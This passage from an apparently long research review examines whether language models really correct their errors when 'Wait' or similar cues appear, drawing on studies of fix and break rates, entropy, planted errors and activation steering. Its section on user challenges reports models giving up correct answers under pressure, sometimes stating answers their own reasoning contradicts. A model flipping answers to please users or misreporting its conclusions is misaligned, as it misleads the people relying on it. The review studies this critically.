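| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 21.8 | 37.1 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 7.2 | 62.0 | 10 |

*Per cent. This report's calculations from the counts of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro.*

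Llama fixed wrong answers about as often as the small Qwen model did, but it abandoned more than a third of its right ones. Its accuracy fell because it had started above its break-even point. On crosswords, the small Qwen model abandoned most of its few right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because more than nine in ten of its first answers were wrong.

These rates are pooled, so 51% is not a reliable rule for deciding which problems deserve a second pass. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the second pass is a fresh attempt that ignores the first. Accuracy is 50% on both passes, and the pooled fix and break rates are both 18%. For the hard problems alone, where p is 10%, the formula predicts a gain of 14.4 points, but the true gain is zero. The prediction is too high because the easy problems supplied a disproportionate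 share of the fixes, which raised the pooled fix rate. The 320,000 pairs also come from only 500 problems, attempted by 20 versions of one model, so the rates may have changed during training.

Used with that caution, the rates help to explain another finding. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro recommend prompting a second pass when the model is uncertain, which they measure by entropy. At each token the entropy is

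H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over the vocabulary, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In mathematics, the fifth of attempts with the highest average entropy gained 15.4 points from the second pass, and the rest gained 5.8. That might suggest that reconsidering works better when the model is unsure.

But the uncertain attempts also had less accurate first answers, at 19.7% against 35.9%. If fix and break rates were the same for all attempts, the formula would predict gains of 14.2 and 6.7 points, close to those observed. Entropy may have helped mainly by picking out attempts that were more often wrong. Consistent with this, entropy had no clear relation to second-pass success in the large set of mathematics attempts after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. However, a smaller test with three differently worded cues found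 a strong relation, so the evidence is mixed.

### Does lower accuracy show that shifts are a symptom of instability?

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude from the low accuracy of attempts with shifts that the shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a way for the model to correct itself. The first part of their case is sound. People who read "Wait, let's re-evaluate" in a model's working shouldn't assume that the answer is now more likely to be right, because in these models it was usually less likely.

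The conclusion about what shifts are is less well supported, because a working monitor would produce much the same pattern. It would start re-checks where the work had gone wrong, and unless it then fixed nearly all the errors, attempts with re-checks would still be less accurate than attempts that never needed one.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 320 of 1,000 attempts would end in a right answer without a re-check. A monitor starts re-checks on 26 attempts, 25 heading for a wrong answer and one heading for a right answer. The re-checks correct three of the 25, and the one heading for a right answer still gets there. Accuracy is then 4 in 26 (15.4%) with a re-check and 319 in 974 (32.8%) without, nearly the same as the 14.4% and 32.7% that the researchers found for the small model. Yet no re-check did any harm, and the number of right answers rose from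 320 to 323.

The researchers anticipated part of this objection. Shifts might be more frequent on hard problems, so they used regressions that compare attempts at the same problem and adjust for temperature. In mathematics, the estimated penalty for a shift fell from 18.4 to 8.3 points for the small model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Differences between problems therefore account for more than half of each gap, but not all of it.

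Results from the second pass also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the problem. With Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of zero, attempts with a shift were 45.1 points less accurate than those without one. When the model answered again, its second answers were still 41.5 points less accurate if the first attempt had contained a shift. The first shift can't have caused this second gap if the second pass started afresh, but if it didn't, the model may have carried over its earlier mistakes.

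Comparing attempts at the same problem does not resolve the main difficulty. Of eight attempts at one problem, some go wrong early. If the model tends to shift in those attempts, the attempts with shifts will be less accurate even if the shifts do no harm. The regressions control for the problem and the temperature, but not for the state of the model's work just before the shift.

The definition of a shift biases the comparison further. A model that writes "Wait, let me double-check", confirms a right answer and stops has started a re-check itself, but this doesn't count as a shift because the model hasn't revised anything. Successful confirmations therefore end up in the group without shifts. When the researchers instead counted any attempt with a cue word, at a temperature of 0.7, the gap in mathematics shrank from 13.9 points to 4.0. This is a rough check, because the shares of flagged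 attempts don't match those in the main analysis, but the gap changed in the expected direction.

The token limit may also matter. The mathematics prompt allowed 750 tokens in all, while the 1.5B model that Aghajohari and colleagues tested averaged about 17,000 per AIME problem. A model that changes method halfway through 750 tokens may not have room to finish. Raising the limit could make shifts look better, or at least show whether running out of space contributes to the penalty.

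The entropy results don't clearly favour instability either. If shifts were a symptom of instability, they should be more frequent when the model is uncertain. They were on crosswords and Rush Hour, but in mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with 42% lower odds of a shift for the small model. The researchers suggest that uncertain mathematical working is often diffuse and has no distinct turning point. That may be right, but the result is also hard to explain if shifts happen because the model notices its own uncertainty and responds to it.

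Changes of mind sometimes go with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models that reason in their activations, without writing the steps down, on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and later switched to another, and accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. Switching may not explain the difference, since the model may switch more often on questions it can solve. The answers it abandoned are better evidence of whether it was correcting errors. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

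### Starting again from just before the shift

The missing experiment would compare what happens with and without a shift from the same starting point. One could take each attempt that contains a shift, cut it just before the cue word, and have the model generate 100 or so continuations from there at a temperature above zero. Because the continuations share the same history, only the random draw during decoding determines whether one begins with "Wait" or something else. Any difference in average accuracy between the two groups must then come from the word drawn and its effect on the rest of the continuation.

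The experimenters would need to sort the continuations by their first words only. Sorting them by whether the model later revised its approach would bring back the selection problem, because revision depends on what happens after the draw. If "Wait" is too rare at some of these points, the experimenters could insert it in half of the continuations and block it in the other half. However, the harm from blocking the end-of-thinking marker suggests that blocking "Wait" could also do harm, and the model might write "But" and re-check anyway.

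Researchers could also use the continuations without a cue to measure how good the work was when the model was about to reconsider, by comparing their accuracy with that of continuations from similar points in other attempts at the same problem. If accuracy was already lower before the re-check, the model tends to start re-checks where its work has gone wrong, as a monitor should. If "Wait" then raises accuracy, the re-checks also help. If the work was as good as elsewhere and "Wait" lowers accuracy, the case for instability would be much stronger. The model might also pick the right moments but rarely fix the mistake. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro have released their models and the intermediate training stages, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

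Theron tested re-checks that start from outside the model. He cut solutions off at the first faulty step, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95% as if the model had stated it, and let the model continue. The low number increased corrections in all four models by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But when he inserted it after a correct step, it made models abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points.

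Let q be the share of re-checks that start on work heading for a wrong answer, a the rate at which re-checks fix such work, and b the rate at which they break work heading for a right answer. Each re-check then changes the expected number of right answers by qa − (1 − q)b, which is positive when q is above b/(a + b). A forced second pass applies to every answer, so its q is the share of first answers that were wrong, 1 − p. For Llama in mathematics, q was 56%, below the 63% needed to break even, so forced re-checks lowered its accuracy. If Llama's own re-checks had the same fix and break rates but started on faulty work more than 63% of the time, they would raise its accuracy. Nobody has measured q for self-started re-checks. It can't be worked out from the final accuracy of attempts with shifts, because when the final answer is wrong, the work may already have been going wrong before the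 shift, or the shift may have caused the error.

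## Does a forced re-check examine the answer or only produce another one?

Published experiments don't settle this question, but they rule out some simple accounts. Much of the gain from a second pass comes from the model finishing work it had left incomplete. Words that express doubt have their own effect, but part of it is to make models change their answers, including correct ones. A few results suggest that models sometimes evaluate their earlier work, but no experiment seems to have combined the controls needed to show it.

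### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model answers wrongly, a program adds "Wait", and the model then gives the right answer. The model may have evaluated its answer, found it faulty and replaced it. It may have ignored the first answer, solved the problem again and happened to get it right. It may have needed more computation, in which case any string that kept it going would have helped. Or it may have responded to the word itself. In training text, "wait" in the middle of an argument probably comes before a correction more often than not, so a model may change its answer after "wait" because changed answers tend to follow that word.

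These explanations predict different things about how many right answers a re-check will change to wrong ones, and about what will happen if a neutral string replaces "Wait".

| Explanation | Fixes and breaks on the same problem | A neutral string of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | More fixes, because the model reconsiders wrong answers more often than right ones | Helps less than "Wait", unless the model checks anyway |
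| Second draw | Equal numbers | Does the same as "Wait" |
| Extra computation | More fixes, because the new attempt is better than the old one | Does the same as "Wait" |
| Message of the word | More of both, because the model changes right and wrong answers alike | Produces fewer changes than "Wait" |

If a re-check is only a second draw that ignores the first answer, average accuracy should stay the same. A model that solves a problem with probability p goes from wrong to right (a fix) with probability (1 − p)p and from right to wrong (a break) with probability p(1 − p). These are equal for any p, so fixes and breaks balance over any mixture of easy and hard problems. The paired results of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro depart from this balance in both directions. The small Qwen model made more than twice as many fixes as breaks in mathematics, and Llama made more breaks than fixes.

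An excess of fixes isn't yet evidence of evaluation, however. Suppose the model reconsiders wrong answers at a rate w and right answers at a rate r, and that each new answer is right with probability p′. Then

fixes / breaks = (1 − p)wp′ / [pr(1 − p′)].

If the new answers are no better than the old ones (p′ = p), the ratio reduces to w/r, which is above 1 only if the model reconsiders its wrong answers more often than its right ones. But if the model reconsiders both equally often (w = r), the ratio is still above 1 whenever p′ is greater than p, as it would be if more working simply improved the model's answers.

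The word "Wait" can also raise accuracy by suggesting that the answer is wrong, even if the model never evaluates that answer. A model that always takes "Wait" to mean "wrong" and switches to another answer will lose every right answer and correct some of the wrong ones. This raises accuracy on problems where few of its first answers were right.

### Can more varied answers look like better reasoning?

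*Does Thinking More always Help?* proposes a version of the second-draw explanation in which forcing makes the draws more varied. Its experiments repeatedly forced three R1-distill models to continue with "Wait". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. With more forcing, accuracy fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens.

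To explain the rise and fall, the paper treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward for an answer follows a bell curve centred on the best answer, μ*, with variance τ². The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(σ² + τ²)) × exp(−(μ − μ*)² / (2(σ² + τ²))).

If the model's answers cluster in the wrong place, spreading them out initially puts more of them near the target, so the exponential term grows. Spreading them further puts most of them far from the target, and the fraction in front shrinks faster than the exponential grows. Let the centre be 3 units off target, with τ = 1. The expected reward is 0.030 when σ² = 1, rises to 0.081 at σ² = 8, and falls back to 0.038 at σ² = 99. The centre never moves, so the model hasn't become any better at aiming. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward peaks when σ²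 + τ² equals the squared distance between the centre and the target. If the centre is within τ of the target, any widening lowers the reward.

The paper supports this with entropy measurements. After each "Wait", the experimenters sampled several answers from the 1.5B model and measured how much they varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 without forcing to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy dropped to 78.3%, about five points below the unforced score.

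This is a plausible account of the fall, but it explains the rise less well. On GSM8K the unforced model was already right more than four times as often as it was wrong. To gain 5.1 points, it had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers, even if it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Blind widening is unlikely to have done this, because the answers to most of these problems were already centred on the target, and in that case the paper's model predicts that widening lowers accuracy from the start. Extra computation explains the rise better, since 385 tokens of working is short for a reasoning model.

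The entropy figures are also too narrow a measure to support the argument. The experimenters sampled answers that followed a given stretch of working, so low entropy means that the working had fixed the answer. Independent attempts at the same problem might still have varied widely. A model that had found a real mistake but not yet repaired it would also become less certain of its answer.

### Combining answers without judging them

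The paper recommends using the tokens for independent attempts and taking a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, voting raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 10 points over a single unforced attempt, while repeated "Wait" lowered it by about 12.

Voting over repeated answers doesn't examine any of them. It works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match, so the right answer can get the most votes even if the model gives it less than half the time. Drawing more answers can therefore improve accuracy if they are combined. A forced re-check normally keeps only the last answer, so plain redrawing can't explain its gains.

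Something similar happens in people. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked participants eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, report the original results alongside their preregistered replication. Errors here are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

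| Study | Second guess | First guess | Second guess alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, so people weren't finding and correcting their mistakes, at least not on balance. Averaging still reduced the error, for a reason that is purely arithmetical. If two guesses g₁ and g₂ have errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error of their average is

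(e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (g₁ − g₂)²/4.

The error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean error of the two guesses, and the average beats the first guess when the guesses differ enough to make up for the second being worse. In the original immediate condition, the two guesses had a mean error of 596.5, and their average had an error of 508. The difference of 88.5 implies that a person's two guesses were typically about 19 percentage points apart.

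Vul and Pashler found that waiting three weeks between guesses increased the benefit of averaging them over using the first guess alone, as one would expect if the guesses became more independent. Steegen and colleagues found that the delay increased the benefit only relative to the second guess, so the evidence on delay is mixed.

The experimenters, not the participants, averaged the guesses. If they had kept only each person's second guess, as a forced re-check keeps the model's second answer, the errors would have been larger. Averaging also wouldn't help with most problems that researchers give to reasoning models. On the triangle problem, a distilled model first answered 113 and later 15, and the average of 64 is not a useful answer. A model that can see both answers could compare them, but it would then be evaluating answers as well as producing them.

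### Building on earlier attempts

*The Sequential Edge* found that building on earlier attempts nearly always beats starting afresh, which seems to contradict the advice to answer in parallel. It tested each model with three, six or nine independent attempts and with the same number of successive steps, in which the model received its previous reasoning and a request to improve it. Each attempt or step could use up to 4,096 tokens, so the total budgets matched. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 76.7% of the problems in six steps and 30.0% in six independent attempts.

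The order of the steps also mattered. The experimenters combined the answers from successive steps using several kinds of weighted vote. Weights that grew steadily towards the later steps matched the best result in 90% of configurations, while weights that decayed quickly after the earliest steps did so in only 17%. Later answers were evidently better than earlier ones. If each step were a fresh draw from the same distribution, they would be equally good and the weights wouldn't matter.

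But successive steps may have done better because they gave the model enough tokens to finish. An independent attempt had to fit into 4,096 tokens, whereas a model working in six steps could spread one solution over more than 24,000. Competition problems often need that much, and successive steps lead by an average of about 19 points on the two AIME tests but only 4.5 on GPQA-Diamond. A comparison with fewer but longer independent attempts would show how much of the lead remains.

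### Checking against a longer first attempt

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested this possibility more directly by comparing a second pass with a longer first one. They had Qwen3-4B answer the MATH500 problems within 4,096 tokens. In one condition, they then showed the model its attempt and asked it to check and revise it. In another, called active verification, they told it to run at least two checks specific to its answer, such as substituting the answer back or solving the problem another way, and to keep the answer if it passed. They also trained a program to select which attempts to verify.

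| Procedure | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit 4,096 | 59.0 | 4,313 | – |
| Always continue | 72.0 | 8,007 | 3.6 |
| Always verify | 75.5 | 8,125 | 2.2 |
| Verify selected attempts | 76.3 | 7,104 | 1.0 |
| One attempt, limit 8,192 | 76.0 | 5,124 | – |

*MATH500, from Dip and colleagues. Accuracy and spoiled answers in per cent of all problems. The token averages include prompts and a short extra call when the model ran out of tokens before it gave an answer.*

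Verification added 16.5 points to the accuracy of a short attempt. A longer first attempt without a re-check (last row) was just as accurate and used fewer tokens than any of the re-checks, which makes the gain less impressive as self-correction.

On GSM8K, Dip and colleagues separate the attempts that ran out of tokens from those that the model completed. Explicitly asking the model to verify its work raised accuracy on the 38 of 1,319 attempts that ran out from 15.8% to 52.6%, a net gain of 14 answers. On the 1,281 completed attempts, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, a net loss of 14, so overall accuracy didn't change. Since verification changed only about 16 right answers to wrong ones in all, it could have corrected at most two or three of the roughly 55 completed answers that were wrong.

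These results strongly favour extra computation as the explanation, at least for this model and these limits. Evaluation may still play a small part, because on MATH500 verification fixed more wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones than the looser request to check and revise, with about the same number of tokens. The instruction to keep an answer that passes may explain why verification spoiled fewer answers, but it less easily explains why it fixed more.

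The same kind of verification lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, from 76.5% to 72.3%. The model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. Substituting a value into an equation can expose a mistake in algebra, but it's hard to see what check would be as decisive for a common-sense question.

### Doubts, irrelevant hints and relevant hints

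If "Wait" helps only by giving the model more computation, other inserted text should work about as well. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested this with eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, on recent competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, cut it off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through, and inserted one of three kinds of text. Some insertions expressed doubt, such as "Wait, let me double-check." Others were hints that a stronger model had written for the problem without giving away the answer. The control insertions were hints for unrelated problems.

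They focused on the points from which the model had failed to reach the right answer in all eight unaided continuations. Irrelevant hints helped very little, expressions of doubt helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more. So the gain from expressing doubt doesn't come only from interrupting the model or giving it more to read.

Part of the gain at these points may come from how the experimenters chose them. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will often fail eight times in a row, and any success in its next eight attempts will then look like an improvement. When Lee and colleagues sampled 64 continuations from each of 76 such points, 28 of the points had at least one success. But choosing points this way inflates the apparent effect of all three kinds of text, so it doesn't explain why doubt did better than irrelevant hints.

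The bigger limitation is that all the interrupted reasoning had ended in a wrong answer, so "I'm not sure this is right" was correct every time. A model that changed its answer without checking would have benefited as much as one that went back and found the error, or possibly more. To tell whether the model was evaluating its reasoning or just reacting to the words, the experimenters would have had to insert the same doubts into reasoning that was going well. An irrelevant hint is also not quite neutral, since it may distract the model.

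The other half of their study did include such reasoning. They picked about 13,400 points where the models had, on their own, written one of nine words such as "wait", "maybe" or "check". From each point they generated eight continuations that kept the word and eight in which the program banned all nine. This comes close to restarting from just before a self-started re-check, which is what comparing self-started and forced re-checks required. Small models used the words often but gained little from them, while larger models gained more. The gains came mainly where the model was uncertain but had a fair chance of reaching the right answer anyway. There, answers became more accurate and less varied.

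Lee and colleagues conclude that re-checking mostly consolidates solutions the model could already reach. Lower variety with higher accuracy is the opposite of what the variance argument requires, and is roughly what one would see if a model compared candidate answers and settled on the better one. But the ban applied to the whole continuation, so it removed every later re-check as well as the one in question, and it may have forced the model into awkward phrasing. Words like "might" and "seems" also often express caution without starting a re-check. The experiment therefore shows that models reason worse when they can't hedge, but not that a particular "wait" made them evaluate anything.

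### "Are you sure?"

The best evidence that words of doubt can act as a message comes from challenging a model's finished answers. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, which challenged the answers of ten language models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The size of the drop depended partly on the exact wording of the challenge.

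Later models behaved similarly. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked two small commercial models nearly 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MathQA, then repeated the same short follow-up nine times.

| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3 → 24.6 | 40.7 → 30.1 |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6 → 26.8 | 41.4 → 36.4 |
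| "You are wrong" | 31.5 → 19.1 | 41.0 → 29.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, on the first turn and on the worst later turn, from He and colleagues.*

Picking the worst turn exaggerates the decline somewhat. Still, when the experimenters took 500 of the problems and just repeated the question to Gemini nine times, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. The number of turns alone doesn't explain the losses, so the follow-ups must have contributed.

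He and colleagues also model the process as a chain with two states, right and wrong. At each turn the model moves from wrong to right with probability a and from right to wrong with probability b. If these probabilities stay constant, accuracy rises or falls towards a/(a + b), which is also the accuracy at which a single re-check makes no difference on average. A model that guessed blindly among k options at every turn would settle at 1/k.

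GPT-4.1-nano's estimated long-run accuracy on MathQA under "You are wrong" is 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same model started at about 10%, and its accuracy rose by about two percentage points under all three follow-ups. The experimenters attribute the rise to random switching. If that's right, the same random switching can look like lost confidence on one test and self-correction on another.

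Recent models vary widely in how they respond to a challenge. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with arguments for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Longer arguments were hardly more effective on average, which again suggests that the amount of text matters little. Every model changed its answer more often when the experimenters attributed the argument to the model itself, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

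Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, likewise found that some models give up correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" while others hold firm, and that their initial accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models withstood repeated challenges better than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write out its working as they do. To show that it evaluates its answers, a model would need to give up wrong ones and keep right ones under the same challenge. Holding firm isn't enough, because a model that never changed an answer would also do that.

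*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that Qwen3 reasoning models under pressure from a user sometimes wrote reasoning that still reached the correct conclusion, then gave a wrong answer. Another language model judged what the reasoning had concluded, so some of these cases may be misreadings. In the rest, the models changed their answer without identifying any error in it in their written reasoning, so the user's message seems to have bypassed evaluation.

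A user's challenge comes after the answer, from someone the model has been trained to please, whereas an inserted "Wait" appears within the model's own reasoning. The "Wait" may therefore put less pressure on the model to change its answer, so we can't assume that it turns as many right answers into wrong ones.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, experimenters need to insert the same trigger after right and wrong answers to the same problems and compare its effect with that of a neutral string of equal length. They could take a few hundred problems that a model solves some of the time, collect right and wrong attempts at each, and stop every attempt where the model was about to finish. The model would then continue each attempt once after "Wait" and once after the neutral string. It would also attempt each problem afresh, to show how often a new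 answer is right without a re-check.

If the model only samples another answer, fixes and breaks will balance after both "Wait" and the neutral string. If it needs more computation, fixes will outnumber breaks by the same margin after either string. If "Wait" acts as a message, fixes and breaks will both become more frequent, but their ratio on a given problem should stay about the same. "Wait" should raise that ratio above what the neutral string achieves only if it leads the model to evaluate its answer.

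The experimenters would have to control the length of both the strings and the continuations, because "Wait" may simply lead to more working. They would also need several neutral strings, since few words are entirely neutral at the end of a solution. For example, "Hmm" suggests doubt and "so" suggests a conclusion. They would need far more data than the 30 AIME problems on which "Wait" beat the other strings of Muennighoff and colleagues by one problem. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between fix rates of 25% and 30% would require about 1,250 wrong answers for each string, and more if many of those answers came from the same problems.

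A reassuring phrase, such as "Good, that works", would make the test more demanding. If a model still rechecked its answer after that phrase, and was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, the phrase couldn't have prompted the corrections.

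## Why would a model catch its errors only when prompted?

One answer is that the model can correct the error but doesn't do so without a prompt. In that case, "Wait" triggers an ability the model wasn't using, without adding any skill or information about the mistake. Experiments with planted mistakes support this for errors that are easy for the model to fix. But a model's own mistakes are mostly harder for it to fix, and a trigger probably helps much less with those.

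### The same mistake in two places

When a model doesn't correct a mistake, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two explanations by putting the same mistake in different places. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and a faulty solution. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the faulty solution is an injected error, meaning that experimenters wrote it into the model's own turn. Tsui left out the token that closes the turn so that the model could continue and correct itself.

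If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message, it has the knowledge it needs. The blind spot measures how much of that ability disappears when the mistake is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means that the model corrects no errors in its own turn. On word problems from GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 65.2% of the errors in the user's message and 1.9% of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971.

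Tsui used three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer given as 3. The second has 1,313 word problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each solution. The third has 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 actually produced. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Word problems | Competition problems |
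|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Own turn, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

*Errors corrected, in per cent, averaged over 14 models, from Tsui.*

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn without any trigger, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, corrected 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, also showed the gap. It corrected 88.4% of the errors in word problems when they were in the user's message and 32.8% when they were in its own turn.

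"Blind spot" may be a misleading name for this, because some of the gap may reflect a strong tendency to stop after an answer rather than an inability to notice errors in one's own text. A model that gets a faulty solution from the user still has a whole reply to write, and can use it to solve the problem afresh. If the same solution appears in the model's own turn, the model has just reached an answer, which is where replies normally end.

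The gap also doesn't seem to come from models resisting corrections to their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) gave four mid-tier models program-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models accepted roughly 80 to 85% of the corrections, about as many as a model that hadn't written the draft. However, they only had to accept a correction they were given, while the models in Tsui's test had to start looking for the mistake themselves, which seems to be where they failed.

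### What "Wait" adds

Tsui reports that appending "Wait" to the faulty solution reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot is a ratio, so this doesn't mean that the models corrected 89.3% of the errors. They still corrected only about half of the errors on the competition problems, but on the trivial questions they did slightly better after "Wait" than when the error was in the user's message.

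The choice of word mattered on the harder sets. "But" and "However" did almost as well as "Wait" on trivial questions but scored nearly 20 points lower on the word problems. This result comes from 14 models and more than a thousand problems, so it is much better evidence for an effect of the word than the one-problem difference Muennighoff and colleagues found on AIME.

Qwen3-14B allows the most direct comparison with a reasoning model, because the same network can run with thinking on or off. Tsui found that, averaged over the three sets, it corrected 11.7% of the errors with thinking off, 86.8% with thinking off and "Wait" added after the error, and 84.3% with thinking on and no "Wait". The figures for Qwen3-32B were 4.5%, 79.3% and 89.4%, so for that model adding "Wait" was somewhat less effective than turning thinking on.

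Whether Qwen3 runs in thinking mode depends on the template, the standard text that surrounds the messages in a conversation. Someone other than the model chooses the template, so even the re-checks that Qwen3 begins unprompted in thinking mode depend partly on that choice.

Reasoning models often begin their corrections with "Wait", the same word that the experimenters inserted for the other models. When QwQ-32B continued from a faulty word problem, its first word was "Wait" in 72.5% of cases. For Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus, the share was 67.7%. Tsui's test can't show how often these models begin the same way after a correct solution, because all 2,047 items contain an error.

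For the same reason, "Wait" never followed a correct answer in this test. If the models took the word as a hint that something was wrong, the hint was always true. On 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model had to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, so it could correct its error by switching to the other number. That wouldn't work on the word problems, where the model had to find the slip or redo the calculation. "Wait" therefore did lead the models to use a real ability to solve these problems. It remains unknown how many right answers the word would have led them to abandon. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment, a version of Llama 3.1-8B abandoned 37% of its right answers after a similar cue.

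The models evidently had enough tokens left to correct themselves but didn't use them. Tsui limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and raising the limit to 4,096 on the competition problems hardly changed how often models corrected errors in their own turn. Microsoft's phi-4, for example, corrected 9.2% under both limits. "Wait" may still help partly by making models write more, but recognizing that 1 + 1 isn't 3 takes very little extra working.

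### Whose turn it is

To investigate why a mistake's location affects whether a model corrects it, Tsui examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found a direction that distinguishes text in the user's turn from text in the model's own. Tsui then tested whether this direction affects correction by steering the models along it as they processed an error in their own turn. Steering with strength s replaces the activation h at a middle layer with h − s·r, where r is the direction. This makes the text look more like the user's.

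The models corrected more errors as the steering strength increased. On the word problems, Llama's correction rate rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at strength 3 and 31.4% at strength 5, while Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 31.4% and then 60.8%. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on these problems. Steering Llama the opposite way at strength 3 stopped it from correcting anything. The direction came from the word problems but mostly worked on the other two sets as well, so it isn't specific to one kind of question.

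Steering didn't raise correction rates to the levels the models reached when the error was in the user's message, which were 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen. On the trivial questions, Llama corrected 48.6% of the errors at steering strength 3 but only 27.3% at strength 5. At strength 5, it sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before it corrected the error, as if its own text had become a message to answer. This fits the suspicion that the gap is related to when a reply normally ends. Steering may work partly by making the model start a new reply.

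We might expect "Wait" to work in the same way, by making the model treat its earlier text as someone else's. Tsui tested this by measuring how far the word moves the activations along the direction. If Δ is the change that "Wait" causes, the part of it that lies along r is equivalent to steering with strength

s = −(Δ · r) / (r · r).

This averaged 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, while steering had clear effects only at strengths of about 2 and above. Yet "Wait" raised Llama's correction rate on the competition problems from 2.0% to 19.4%, and Qwen's from 14.1% to 44.2%. Judging by this layer, the word must therefore work mostly by another route. Tsui suggests that it relies on an association from the original training text, where words like "Wait" often come before a re-evaluation. That is plausible, but nobody has traced this route as Tsui traced the first.

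*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers independent evidence that apparent authorship matters. Its experiments presented the same claim to a model either as part of its own reasoning or as coming from outside. The model made more corrections when the claim was presented as someone else's than when it was told to distrust itself or when the claim was repeated within its reasoning. Each setting had only 30 cases, too few to support much finer comparisons. The experimenters also couldn't predict from the model's final-layer activations which individual errors it would correct, so the internal mechanism is still unknown there too.

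### From a prompted check to an unprompted one

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models normally submit the polished version, so a model sees few examples of someone correcting a mistake. If that is the cause, a model trained on examples that include corrections should catch its errors without being prompted.

To find out, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included such corrections, then repeated the test without adding "Wait". The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average.

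| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own turn, before → after | 13.6 → 61.9 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 2.0 → 23.2 |
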